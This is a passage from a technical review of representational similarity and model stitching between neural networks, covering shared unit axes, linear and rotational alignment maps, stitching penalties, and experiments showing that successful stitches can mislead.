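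Models disagree more on some inputs than on others. Saha and colleagues scored each image by how tightly the different models' vectors for it cluster in the common space. The vectors cluster tightly for typical, uncluttered members of a category and scatter for ambiguous or unusual images. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, tested whether such scores carry over to a new model. They aligned three vision models on 1,024 images, measured how far each image's vectors lay from the consensus, and compared these distances with those for a fourth model. The correlation was between 0.21 and 0.43, depending on which model they left out. So some images are harder to align across models, though most of the variation is specific to the model. Testing a translated readout only on clear examples will probably overstate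 how well it works on difficult ones.

### Is relabelling the units enough?

If a new seed only shuffled the units, one could translate a readout by finding each unit's counterpart and copying its weight. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared this one-to-one matching with rotations and general linear maps across dozens of vision models and thousands of pairs of layers. Rotations aligned the models nearly as well as general linear maps did. Matching single units worked less well but still better than chance, so individual axes carry some shared structure.

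De Varda and colleagues measured how much of this structure exists in a language model's residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. For each unit in one model, they used one set of sentences to find the most strongly correlated unit in another model, then measured the pair's correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after applying a random rotation to one of the models. The rotation preserves the geometry, so any drop in correlation must come from the loss of the original axes.

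The average correlation between a unit and its best counterpart was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Two copies of the same model trained from different seeds reached 0.30, with a similar drop after rotation. At a correlation of 0.30, a unit's best counterpart predicts only about 9 percent of its variance, so copying weights from unit to unit would ruin most readouts. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that made the units match best, and for every model it gave a much better match than the original axes. They describe the axes as partially canonical.

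The axes of the residual stream are therefore not entirely arbitrary, although *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) took it as established that they are. That paper found that allowing a rotation improved the match between vision transformers, and the advice to allow one still holds.

The axes seem to matter more in vision and hearing than in language. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes between people, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. De Varda and colleagues report that matching these systems along their original axes comes much closer to the fit of the best possible rotation than it does for language models.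 They suggest that language may force a network to reuse the same units for many purposes.

### Why some axes are shared

One likely cause is the nonlinear function that each unit applies separately. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers while pushing one layer's units either towards or away from those of a reference network. Whichever layer was pushed, classifiers pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. This fits the idea that some axes suit the task better than others, but the gap could have other causes. Their measure of alignment also depends on the overall geometry, so lowering it may have harmed the geometry as well as the axes. Imitating a trained network may also help for reasons unrelated to its axes.

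*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues mathematically that good performance alone forces networks to share the same unit axes when the task is hard and the networks have no spare capacity. Real networks usually have plenty of spare capacity, which might explain why their axes only partly agree.

The advantage of the original axes over random ones is harder to explain in the residual stream, because no nonlinear function acts on its units one at a time. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in seed at 29 points during training. The advantage averaged 0.003 at the start and rose to 0.014 by the end, so training creates most of it. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the existing axes differently from other directions.

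Rotations can still align networks that share axes, because relabelling the units is itself a special kind of rotation. With enough data, Procrustes alignment can find it. When data are scarce, noise may determine whether the method selects a map that pairs up units or one that mixes all of them, because it favours neither. De Varda and colleagues also found that readouts for grammar and word meaning put more of their weight on a few units along the original axes than along rotated ones. One could therefore prefer, among rotations that fit about equally well, those that keep readouts concentrated on a few units. Ordinary Procrustes alignment has no such preference, but Andreella and colleagues added a similar one for nearby voxels.

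### What the nonlinear function does to the map

Whether a linear map is enough may depend on where in a layer researchers record. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained copies of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, from different seeds and fitted linear maps between them, both before and after each layer applied its nonlinear function. Before the function, the copies were nearly linearly related at every layer. After it, the fit was much worse, especially in the intermediate layers, but it recovered at the next layer's input. Thobani and colleagues call this pattern zippering, because the networks diverge and then realign like the two sides of a zip.

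A two-unit example shows how this can happen. Suppose that network B's values are network A's rotated by 90 degrees, and that both networks then apply the common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two inputs give (1, −1) and (1, −2) in network A, and therefore (1, 1) and (2, 1) in network B. After the function, network A has (1, 0) for both inputs, while network B's values are unchanged. No map from A to B, linear or otherwise, can then recover the difference between the inputs, although a rotation could before the function was applied.

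Thobani and colleagues used a smooth version of this function, which squeezes negative values together without merging them, so they could undo it in one network, apply a linear map, and reapply it to predict the other network. This three-step map predicted activations much better than a linear map alone, and matching individual units did worst. A far more flexible seven-layer network trained on a million examples did little better than the three-step map, which was therefore probably close to the best possible. This suggests taking a probe's activations from before the nonlinear function where possible.

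### Maps between animals

In the same study, Thobani and colleagues asked which family of maps suits real brains. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of maps that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because a very flexible map can also make different brain areas look alike, so they also checked that each kind of map matched the same area in two individuals more closely than it matched different areas.

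Recordings of single neurons from 31 mice viewing 118 visual stimuli gave the same ranking as the artificial networks. Matching single neurons did worst, linear maps did better, and maps that roughly accounted for the nonlinear function did best. But the electrodes reach only a small sample of each mouse's neurons, so a neuron's true counterpart in another mouse was often missing from the data. This must account for some of the failure of one-to-one matching.

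Thobani and colleagues also used fMRI recordings from seven visual areas of people viewing 1,000 photographs. Ridge regression, which fits a general linear map while keeping its weights small, worked best. Correcting for the nonlinear function brought no clear benefit, perhaps because each voxel pools the activity of so many neurons. Matching single voxels did poorly, as did maps that used only a few voxels at a time. The comparison did not test rotations separately, so it doesn't show whether mapping between people's visual areas requires a general linear map or whether a rotation, which also mixes voxels, would be enough.

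These results are compatible with those of Khosla and colleagues, because axes can agree across individuals more than chance would predict and still agree too little for one-to-one matching to work. Thobani and colleagues propose a compromise for future work, in which a map may mix units freely within certain small groups but not across them. *Convergent Learning* had earlier found a precedent for this in artificial networks. Besides units that could be paired one to one, it found groups of units that spanned similar spaces in two networks even though the individual units did not match.

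## How does a learned stitching layer join two networks?

In model stitching, a researcher passes the output of the early layers of one network, the sender, through a small trained map into the late layers of another, the receiver. The researcher then tests the map by measuring how well the combined network does the receiver's task. Procrustes alignment and the SRM instead fit their maps by how closely they reproduce activations.

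### The procedure

Stitching starts from two trained networks and takes five steps:

1. Freeze every weight in both networks.
2. Cut each network at one layer. Keep the sender's layers up to its cut and the receiver's layers after its cut.
3. Insert a small map, the stitching layer, that turns the sender's activations into activations of the receiver's width.
4. Train only this map.
5. Run the stitched model on new inputs and compare its performance with that of the intact receiver.

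In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid of image positions, each with a list of channel values. The usual stitching layer is a 1 by 1 convolution, which multiplies the list at every position by the same matrix and adds the same constants, so it cannot move information between positions. With 64 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, it has 4,160 adjustable numbers, while an affine map of the whole layer would have almost 17 million. In a transformer, the stitching layer applies one affine map to every token. When two convolutional layers' grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, first resize the sender's grid by interpolation.

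Researchers keep the map small because a powerful one could learn the task itself and make any sender look compatible. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) also tried convolutions as large as 9 by 9, which can draw on neighbouring positions. These barely changed the results for two networks trained from different seeds, so the networks probably keep much the same information at the same places in the image.

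### The stitching penalty

Write f for the sender's early layers, s for the stitching layer and g for the receiver's late layers. The stitched model computes g(s(f(x))) for an input x. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the lowest loss that any permitted s can reach, minus the receiver's own loss:

penalty = minₛ L(g ∘ s ∘ f) − L(receiver).

The loss L is often the error rate on test data. Suppose the receiver misclassifies 8 percent of images from ten equally common classes, and the stitched model misclassifies 10 percent. The penalty is two percentage points. Some researchers instead report relative accuracy, which here is 90/92, or 97.8 percent. Retention, which first subtracts the 10 percent accuracy of guessing from both accuracies, is 80/82, or 97.6 percent.

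A penalty of zero means the receiver performs as well with the sender's early layers as with its own, and a negative penalty means it performs better with the sender's. Training may not find the best stitching layer, so a high measured penalty can result from poor training rather than incompatible networks.

### Direct matching and task-loss matching

Direct matching fits the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations at the cut. Both networks are shown the same inputs, and the layer is the affine map with the smallest squared error. If the rows of A are the sender's activation vectors, with a 1 added to each for the constant, and the rows of B are the receiver's, the solution is A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. This method needs no labels or gradual training. It also needs few images, because each one supplies a pair of vectors for every position on the grid, though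 neighbouring positions are similar and so add less independent information than their number suggests. Balogh and Jelasity used only 100 images.

Task-loss matching trains the stitching layer to bring the stitched model's outputs close to a target. Training passes the error back through the receiver's frozen layers to adjust the stitching layer. The target is usually the correct label, but it can also be the receiver's own output, which requires no labels. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) found in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that both targets led to the same main conclusions. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes a version that uses the sender's output as the target.

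The cat and dog from the first section show how the two methods can differ. Network A represents them as (2, 0) and (0, 1), and network B as (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Suppose B's remaining layers add the two numbers and answer "cat" if the sum is positive. Direct matching finds the 90-degree turn, which reproduces B's vectors exactly. Task-loss matching could just as well find the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y, 0). The cat becomes (2, 0) and the dog (−1, 0), so the sums are still 2 and −1 and the answers are correct, even though B itself never represents a cat as (2, 0). Balogh and Jelasity argue that this freedom makes task-loss matching a misleading measure of similarity.

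### Why use a trained layer at all?

A simpler test would be to plug the sender's layers directly into the receiver. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) did this with image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, and the error rate exceeded 99 percent. Even two networks that differ only in the order of their units would fail this test.

Full fine-tuning retrains all of the receiver's late layers on the sender's activations. These layers have so many adjustable weights that they can make up for a poor sender. Bansal and colleagues found that such retraining can fail to distinguish a trained sender from one with random weights.

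A linear probe on the sender's layer avoids that problem, but it can only use information that a weighted sum can extract. Much of the information in early layers becomes usable only after further processing, so these layers tend to score badly even in an excellent network. Stitching instead processes the sender's output with the receiver's late layers, which are fixed and can extract more than a linear probe. It also tests whether layers trained in one network can use another network's representations, which a newly trained probe does not.

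### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers to find out whether the differences between separately trained networks were "genuine or just apparent". Their receiver was AlexNet, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which had an error rate of 43 percent on its own. The senders had similar designs but were trained on ImageNet, on a collection of scenes called Places, or on both. Lenc and Vedaldi trained each stitching layer on ImageNet labels and called the stitched networks Franken-CNNs.

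| Cut at convolutional layer | Error, ImageNet sender | Error, Places sender | Error, sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The networks were interchangeable at the first layer. At the fifth, performance fell by 7 points with the ImageNet sender and by 22 with the Places sender, which had not been trained to distinguish ImageNet's objects. The sender trained on both collections did nearly as well as the ImageNet one, so most of the gap comes from what the Places network had not learned.

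Lenc and Vedaldi also noticed early on that matching a network's activations more closely does not guarantee more accurate classification. In a related experiment, they turned images upside down and fitted maps to undo the effect on AlexNet's activations. From the third layer on, maps fitted to the activations reproduced them more closely than maps fitted to the classification task, but led to more classification errors.

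### Comparing the two kinds of matching

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of networks with the same design but different starting weights. With task-loss matching, stitched 20-layer ResNets came close to the receiver's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at most layers. The worst result, from stitching after the first convolutional layer, was still 80 percent of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at others.

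Part of the reason is that the directions of greatest variation dominate the squared error, but the receiver may not use them. When Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the stitching layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, task-loss matching clearly outperformed direct matching because it could keep the dimensions that affected the receiver's output. Task-loss matching sometimes got stuck on a poor map when it started from random values, but it worked consistently when it started from the direct-matching solution.

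They also stitched larger networks that predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces, such as whether a person is smiling. With a sender that differed only in its training run, task-loss matching reached 99.8 to 100.1 percent of the receiver's accuracy, depending on the layer. With a sender trained on ImageNet, task-loss matching reached 97.0 to 99.8 percent, and direct matching reached 93.5 to 97.7 percent.

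These figures overstate how well the stitched models perform, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute already achieves 87.6 percent of the receiver's accuracy. If we subtract this baseline, the worst task-loss result for the ImageNet sender falls from 97.0 to about 76 percent, and the worst direct-matching result from 93.5 to about 47 percent. For the senders trained on faces, even the worst direct-matching result stays near 90 percent. A difference in seed therefore had little effect here, while a difference in training data removed up to half of the performance above baseline when the map was trained by direct matching.

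### Stitching at every layer

Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that had the same design but different random seeds, testing one layer at a time. They used CIFAR-10 and several designs, including ResNet-18, ResNet-164 and a vision transformer. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, and the result was similar for networks trained on separate sets of images. They call this property stitching connectivity and conjecture that it holds for almost all pairs of networks trained by the same procedure.

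Networks trained by different methods were also compatible. Every layer of a supervised network learns from labels, whereas all but the last layer of a self-supervised network learn from unlabelled images, for example to give similar vectors to two altered versions of a photograph. Bansal and colleagues used networks trained with three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, as senders for a supervised ImageNet network. The penalties were at most about 5 points.

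They also used an untrained network with random weights as a sender, to check that the stitching layer was not learning the task by itself. The penalty was high at late layers, as expected, but low at the earliest ones. Because random early layers do almost as well as trained ones, a low penalty at an early cut is weak evidence of shared learning. The same caution applies to Lenc and Vedaldi's perfect result at the first layer.

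The sender's training labels mattered mainly for its late layers. When a sender had learned only to tell animals from objects, the first half of its layers worked as well in a ten-class receiver as the receiver's own layers, but its later layers did worse. Senders trained with a tenth or half of their labels randomized gave a similar result, but one trained on entirely random labels did not. So a readout for dog breeds might transfer from the early layers of a network that never learned breeds, but probably not from its late layers.

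### When a better sender improves the receiver

Some of the penalties were negative. Bansal and colleagues trained a receiver on 10,000 images and stitched it to senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. The receiver was more accurate with the sender trained on 25,000 images than with its own early layers. The stitching procedure was the same for every sender, so the stitching layer's extra training cannot explain why this sender did best.

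The same happened with senders that were wider or had trained for longer. Wide senders improved narrow receivers, but narrow senders made wide receivers worse. The better network's activations seem to be an improved version of the weaker network's, at least for this task, rather than features the weaker network can't use. Retention can therefore exceed 100 percent when measured against the receiver's own performance.

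Results with larger models show the same asymmetry. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, stitched vision models that differ in training data and objective. CLIP, the weakest of their four models, worked well as a receiver for a strong sender but limited the performance of stronger receivers when it was the sender, presumably because its early layers had discarded details that later layers could not restore.

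### Stitching large vision models

In most of their experiments, Mai and colleagues used DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Both have 24 layers. The task was to classify satellite images. Neither model has an output layer for this, so they trained a linear classifier on the final activations. Their stitching layer was usually a small two-layer network applied to each token, which is more flexible than an affine map.

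Both standard ways of fitting the stitching layer worked poorly at early cuts. Direct matching left only small errors at the cut, but these grew through the frozen layers. In task-loss matching, the training signal had to pass back through those same layers to reach the stitching layer. With DINOv2 as the sender and a cut at layer 2, task-loss matching reached only 25.1 percent accuracy, compared with 46.7 percent for DINOv2 alone and 53.5 percent for SigLIP2 alone.

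Mai and colleagues solved this by first training the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's final activations, which requires no labels, and then training it further on the task loss. The table shows the accuracy with DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP2 as receiver.

| How the stitching layer was trained | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 39.4% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
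| Direct matching, then task loss | 33.1% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Matching final activations, then task loss | 51.7% | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

The same two networks, joined at the same point, can look incompatible or nearly compatible depending on how the researcher trains the map between them. With the best training method, an affine stitching layer reached only 26.1 percent at layer 2 but 69.6 percent at layer 22, so a simple map may be enough for late layers even when the two models were trained very differently.

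The stitched models in the table often beat both original models, but the stitching layer had the advantage of training on satellite images. To control for this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of layer into each model on its own. At layer 22 these controls reached 69.9 percent for DINOv2 and 68.9 percent for SigLIP2, so stitching the two models together added about two points. The measured margin is larger at layer 6, but the controls there are a poor baseline because they scored below the untouched models. An inserted layer that passed its input on unchanged would have done better.

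A stitching layer can sometimes be reused for a new task without refitting. Mai and colleagues fitted one at layer 22 to match the receiver's final activations on 1.1 million general images, then froze it and trained only a linear classifier for the satellite images. Accuracy was 53.8 percent, compared with 54.7 percent when they fitted the stitching layer on satellite images too.

### When similar activations guarantee a low penalty

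Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that if two representations are similar enough, the stitching penalty must be small. Their proof measures loss by squared error and depends on three quantities:

- R is the receiver's own mean squared error.
- m is the mean squared distance between the receiver's activations and the best linear prediction of them from the sender's. It is small when the main directions of variation in the two representations line up.
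- κ is the most by which the receiver's late layers can magnify a difference between two activation vectors.

The best linear stitching layer then has an error of at most

R + κ²m + 2κ√(mR) = (√R + κ√m)².

To see why, suppose the stitching layer is the direct-matching map. Its activations are off by a root-mean-square distance of √m, which moves the receiver's outputs by at most κ√m. Those outputs were already √R from the right answers, and at worst the two distances add. If R is 0.04, m is 0.01 and κ is 2, the stitched model's error is at most (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16, and the penalty is at most 0.12. If κ is 20, the bound on the error rises to 4.84 and is practically useless.

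Each frozen layer can magnify differences, so κ can be very large for an early cut. This is consistent with the trouble Mai and colleagues had with direct matching at early layers. The guarantee also doesn't hold in reverse, because two networks can stitch well despite dissimilar activations if the differences lie in directions that don't affect the receiver's output. For example, appending a thousand random numbers to each of the sender's activation vectors would lower many similarity scores, but a stitching layer can give those numbers zero weight.

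Insulla and colleagues prove a separate result for receivers whose remaining part is linear, such as a single readout with weights w. After a linear stitching layer S, the readout's score for a sender's activation vector x is w·(Sx), which equals (Sᵀw)·x. Training S can make Sᵀw equal any weight vector, so the best stitched model is exactly as good as the best linear readout trained directly on the sender. Task-loss matching through one readout, using labels for its concept, therefore amounts to training a new probe, and a high score is no evidence that the old readout transferred. Testing transfer requires fitting S without that concept's labels, for example by direct matching, and then applying the readout unchanged.

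### How stitching differs from hyperalignment

Hyperalignment learns one map from each brain into a common space, while stitching learns a separate map for each ordered pair of networks. For ten networks, hyperalignment needs ten maps per layer and stitching needs 90. Adding an eleventh network requires 20 more maps with stitching, but only one more with hyperalignment if the common space stays fixed.

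The direction of stitching matters because a stitching layer, unlike an orthogonal map, may discard information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, point out that a network layer turns its input into its output, but it may be impossible to recover the input from the output. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers and found that accuracy often differed considerably between the two directions. They therefore recommend stitching in both directions and reporting the worse result.

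Hyperalignment counts every mismatch between activation vectors, while the stitching penalty counts only errors that change the receiver's performance. Cross-entropy loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct labels. Almudévar and Ortega show that with this loss, the penalty (with negative values set to zero) equals the information about the labels that the receiver's own activations provide beyond the sender's. Only information that the receiver's frozen late layers can use after one of the permitted maps counts, so a different receiver or a more flexible stitching layer can change the penalty for the same sender.

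In brain research, the nearest equivalent to a stitching test is between-subject classification, which applies a decoder trained on one person's voxels to another person's mapped activity. The decoder stands in for the later stages of the first person's brain, because no one can feed the mapped activity into those stages directly.

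## Does a successful stitch show that two networks hold the same information?

A successful stitch suggests, but does not prove, that the sender and the receiver represent similar information. The receiver's late layers learned to process the receiver's own activations, so if they can also process the sender's after a simple map, the sender's activations presumably contain the same information. Bansal and colleagues applied this reasoning to the low stitching penalties between networks trained from different seeds. Later experiments found cases where it fails, and these cases affect how one should test a translated readout.

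### Late layers in place of early ones

Bansal and colleagues had stitched only layers at matching depths. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. They expected each sender layer to fit one or two receiver layers at about the same depth.

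A sender layer worked with any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier. Even the last block of one network could feed the first block of another, and the stitched model still classified images accurately. Stitching from an early layer to a much later one failed. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitching layers were not simply learning the task by themselves.

Researchers usually assume that a network discards detail as it processes an image, in which case its first and last blocks cannot hold the same information. Hernandez and colleagues considered several explanations for successful stitching. Networks may discard less than people think, or the stitching layer may only need to pass on the image's class. The stitching layer may also get the right answer by producing activations quite unlike the receiver's own, which they call hacking. To test for hacking,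 they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own, and compared this with the error of a map trained to match those activations directly. The maps trained on the task were usually further off, but not by the orders of magnitude the researchers had predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

### Activations the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity found better evidence for hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then stitched layers within each network and between networks. A layer's best match should be itself within one network, and the layer at the same depth in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer, with layers scored by the stitched model's accuracy.

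| Comparison | Task-loss matching | Direct matching | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one ResNet | 63.8% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Within one transformer | 24.2% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Between ResNets | 35.3% | 66.4% | 12.5% |
| Between transformers | 10.0% | 11.9% | 8.3% |

The failures within a single network are striking because training started from the direct-matching solution, which for a layer stitched to itself is the map that changes nothing. Training on the task loss then moved the map away from this solution. The rankings somewhat exaggerate the problem, since many stitched models came close to full accuracy and tiny differences decided which layer ranked first.

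For each layer, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector to distinguish the layer's activations for CIFAR-10 images from its activations for unrelated images. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the activations produced by task-loss matching from the receiver's own. With direct matching, the activations looked abnormal only when the stitched model's accuracy was low.

A probe trained on the receiver's normal activations may give arbitrary scores on abnormal ones, even when the stitched model's final answers are correct. Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching. To check that its score falls when a layer loses useful information, they removed dimensions from layers and measured how much accuracy linear probes lost. Across three image collections and two network designs, the average rank correlation between this loss and the dissimilarity estimated by direct matching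 was 0.86 to 0.92.

### Colour in place of digits

Networks often learn shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. Two networks can then give the same answers for different reasons. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built a case in which they knew each network's cue in advance. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained two ResNet-18s:

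- The digit network learned to name the digit. Its backgrounds had random colours, so only shape was useful.
- The colour network learned to name the background colour. Its digits were random, so shape was useless.

They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every cut, the stitched model was more accurate than the digit network alone, which scored 97.8 percent on these images. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible, although one had learned colours and the other had learned shapes.

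Smith and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the stitching layer had recovered information about shape that the colour network carried but didn't use. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits, then trained and tested the stitching layer on plain patches. The receiver had an accuracy of 99.0 percent on its own task. The stitched model reached 100 percent at every cut, although none of the patches contained a shape. The stitching layer had learned to turn the sender's activations for a colour into something that the receiver classified as a particular digit.

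An untrained sender also reached 100 percent on the plain patches. Bansal and colleagues had used untrained senders to check the stitching layer, and Insulla and colleagues suggest using them to measure the layer's unwanted learning. The check works when a task requires trained early layers, but different colours are still easy to separate after passing through random layers. A high score from an untrained sender shows that the test is too easy. Even if the score is low, a trained sender and its receiver may use different cues.

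### Shifted labels, noise and birdsong

In another test, Smith and colleagues used the same network as sender and receiver. They trained it on grey digits, cut it, and rejoined it with a stitching layer trained on shifted labels, so that a 0 counted as a 1, a 1 as a 2, and so on. Accuracy was lower at early cuts, but at later ones it was about as high as the original network's. The stitching layer could have preserved everything by leaving the activations unchanged, but the shifted labels led it to learn a different map. If we used the learned map to translate a readout for the digit 1, the readout would respond to images of 0.

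Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with random numbers. For each class, they drew one random vector and made a cluster of noisy copies around it, without using any images. They stitched these clusters into a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table shows this result with three others, all for the most likely class only. In each case, they trained and tested the stitching layer on the sender's kind of data.

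| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final linear layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters into ImageNet network | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet network into stylized-image network | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
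| Stylized-image network into ImageNet network | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Each column gives the part of the receiver directly after the stitching layer. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the third row, where it is the receiver's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The birdsong network classifies recordings of ten kinds of bird, converted into pictures of sound. Smith and colleagues fed it the sender network's activations for ten classes of photographs, each paired with one kind of bird. Stitching beat the baseline only when the stitching layer came right before the final linear layer. Insulla and colleagues' result implies that a stitching layer in that position can reproduce any linear readout trained on the sender, so this success shows only that the sender separates its ten classes well. That doesn't explain the result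 for the random clusters, which reached 96.6 percent with several nonlinear blocks after the stitching layer.

The stylized-image network learned from versions of ImageNet photographs with misleading textures, so it had to rely on shape. Networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture. The texture-based sender still worked when stitched into the shape-based receiver from the third block on.

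Smith and colleagues also stitched the encoder of an autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing to the decoder of one trained on digits, and the stitched network turned pictures of clothing into recognizable digits. In one version, they fitted the map by matching activation vectors, as in direct matching, but paired each clothing picture with whichever digit made the total distance smallest. Matching activations therefore doesn't prevent misleading stitches if the pairs are arbitrary.

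### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues argue that these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. A little linear algebra shows why this can be enough. Suppose the sender's activations form K clusters with centres c₁ to c_K, and that no centre is a weighted sum of the others. For any K target vectors t₁ to t_K, there is then a matrix S with

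Scᵢ = tᵢ for every i.

The targets could be the receiver's typical activation vectors for any K classes, in any order, just as a linear map in two dimensions could send the cat and dog vectors to any two targets. An individual input has the activation vector cᵢ + e, where e is its small offset from the cluster's centre, and S sends it to tᵢ + Se. If the clusters are tight and S does not magnify e too much, the result is close enough to tᵢ for the receiver to give the desired answer.

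A stitching layer in a convolutional network has less freedom because it must apply the same matrix at every position in the image. This may be one reason the random clusters failed at early cuts, where the grid of positions is large. To test their account, Smith and colleagues widened the random clusters. As the radius grew from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy with a digit receiver fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent. Their account predicts this fall, but it is too small to show that separation explains everything.

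Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the task's labels that the other does. By this definition, colour and shape are equivalent when every digit has its own colour. A successful stitch can therefore show that two representations are equivalent for one set of labels, but not that they are equivalent in general.

They also prove that similarity for a detailed task implies similarity for any coarser task that merges its labels. If two networks contain the same information about dog breeds, they also contain the same information about whether a dog is a terrier. Similarity for the coarser task does not imply similarity for the detailed one, and only similarity for reconstructing the input implies similarity for every task. So even if a stitch works perfectly on ten classes of object, we learn little about whether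 the networks hold the same information about differences within a class.

Networks trained from different seeds may still hold much of the same information. Rotations fitted without labels suggest that they do, at least in their last layers. But the high accuracy of stitches trained on labels supports this conclusion less than Bansal and colleagues thought.

Smith and colleagues also question whether a negative stitching penalty shows that the sender is better. Adding a trained stitching layer to the digit network, with no other network involved, raised its accuracy from 97.8 to 99.5 percent on images where colour and digit went together. The network trained on plain patches scored 68.6 percent on those images, but 98.5 percent with the digit network as its sender. With the roles reversed, the digit network reached 99.9 percent, so each network would count as better than the other.

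### What could not be stitched

Some stitches failed. The stylized-image network never came close to the baseline as a sender for the ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the sender's lower accuracy on its own task, 56.2 percent, since a less accurate network probably separates its classes less cleanly. In a smaller convolutional network, a digit receiver had 88 percent accuracy on its own. With a colour sender, its accuracy was only about 77 percent at the first two cuts, but about 97 percent or more at the next two.

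A failed stitch is hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good map. When Smith and colleagues stitched random clusters into a VGG19 network, accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent depending only on the stitching layer's starting weights. They also ran their ImageNet experiments for only 20 passes through the data and did not tune the training settings. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching a suitable way to find evidence that two networks are incompatible. That seems reasonable only if several attempts fail and the same training procedure succeeds on an easier pair.

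### Inputs the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept these criticisms but think that stitching can be repaired. A network that recognizes colour ignores changes of shape, and one that recognizes shape ignores changes of colour. Their method tests whether the receiver ignores the same differences as the sender:

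1. Take a training image and record the sender's activations for it at the cut.
2. Start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations are almost the same as for the original.
3. Do this for every training image, and train the stitching layer on the new images. Use the receiver's own response to each new image as the target.
4. Test the stitched model on ordinary images.

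The sender gives almost the same activations for a photograph of a cat and for its synthetic partner. If the receiver also responds to the two images alike, the stitching layer learns the right translation and works on ordinary photographs. If the receiver does not recognize a cat in the synthetic image, the stitching layer learns to turn the sender's activations for a cat into the receiver's response to something else, so it makes errors when tested on photographs.

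The target has to come from the receiver. If the target were the label "cat", the synthetic images would change nothing, because the sender's activations and the label would both be the same as before. Athanasiadis and colleagues used this as a check. Stitching layers trained on labels performed about as well with CIFAR-10's synthetic images as with the originals, so the synthetic images had kept the information the sender uses.

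For the main experiment, they added coloured pixels to CIFAR-10 photographs, with a different colour for each class. A ResNet-18 trained on these photographs relied on the pixels and did barely better than guessing on ordinary ones. They stitched it into a network trained on ordinary photographs and measured how closely the stitched model's output probabilities agreed with the receiver's. With ordinary stitching, agreement was high at late cuts for both direct matching and output matching. With the synthetic images, agreement fell quickly to chance. Direct matching therefore fixes abnormal activations but can still make networks that rely on different cues look alike.

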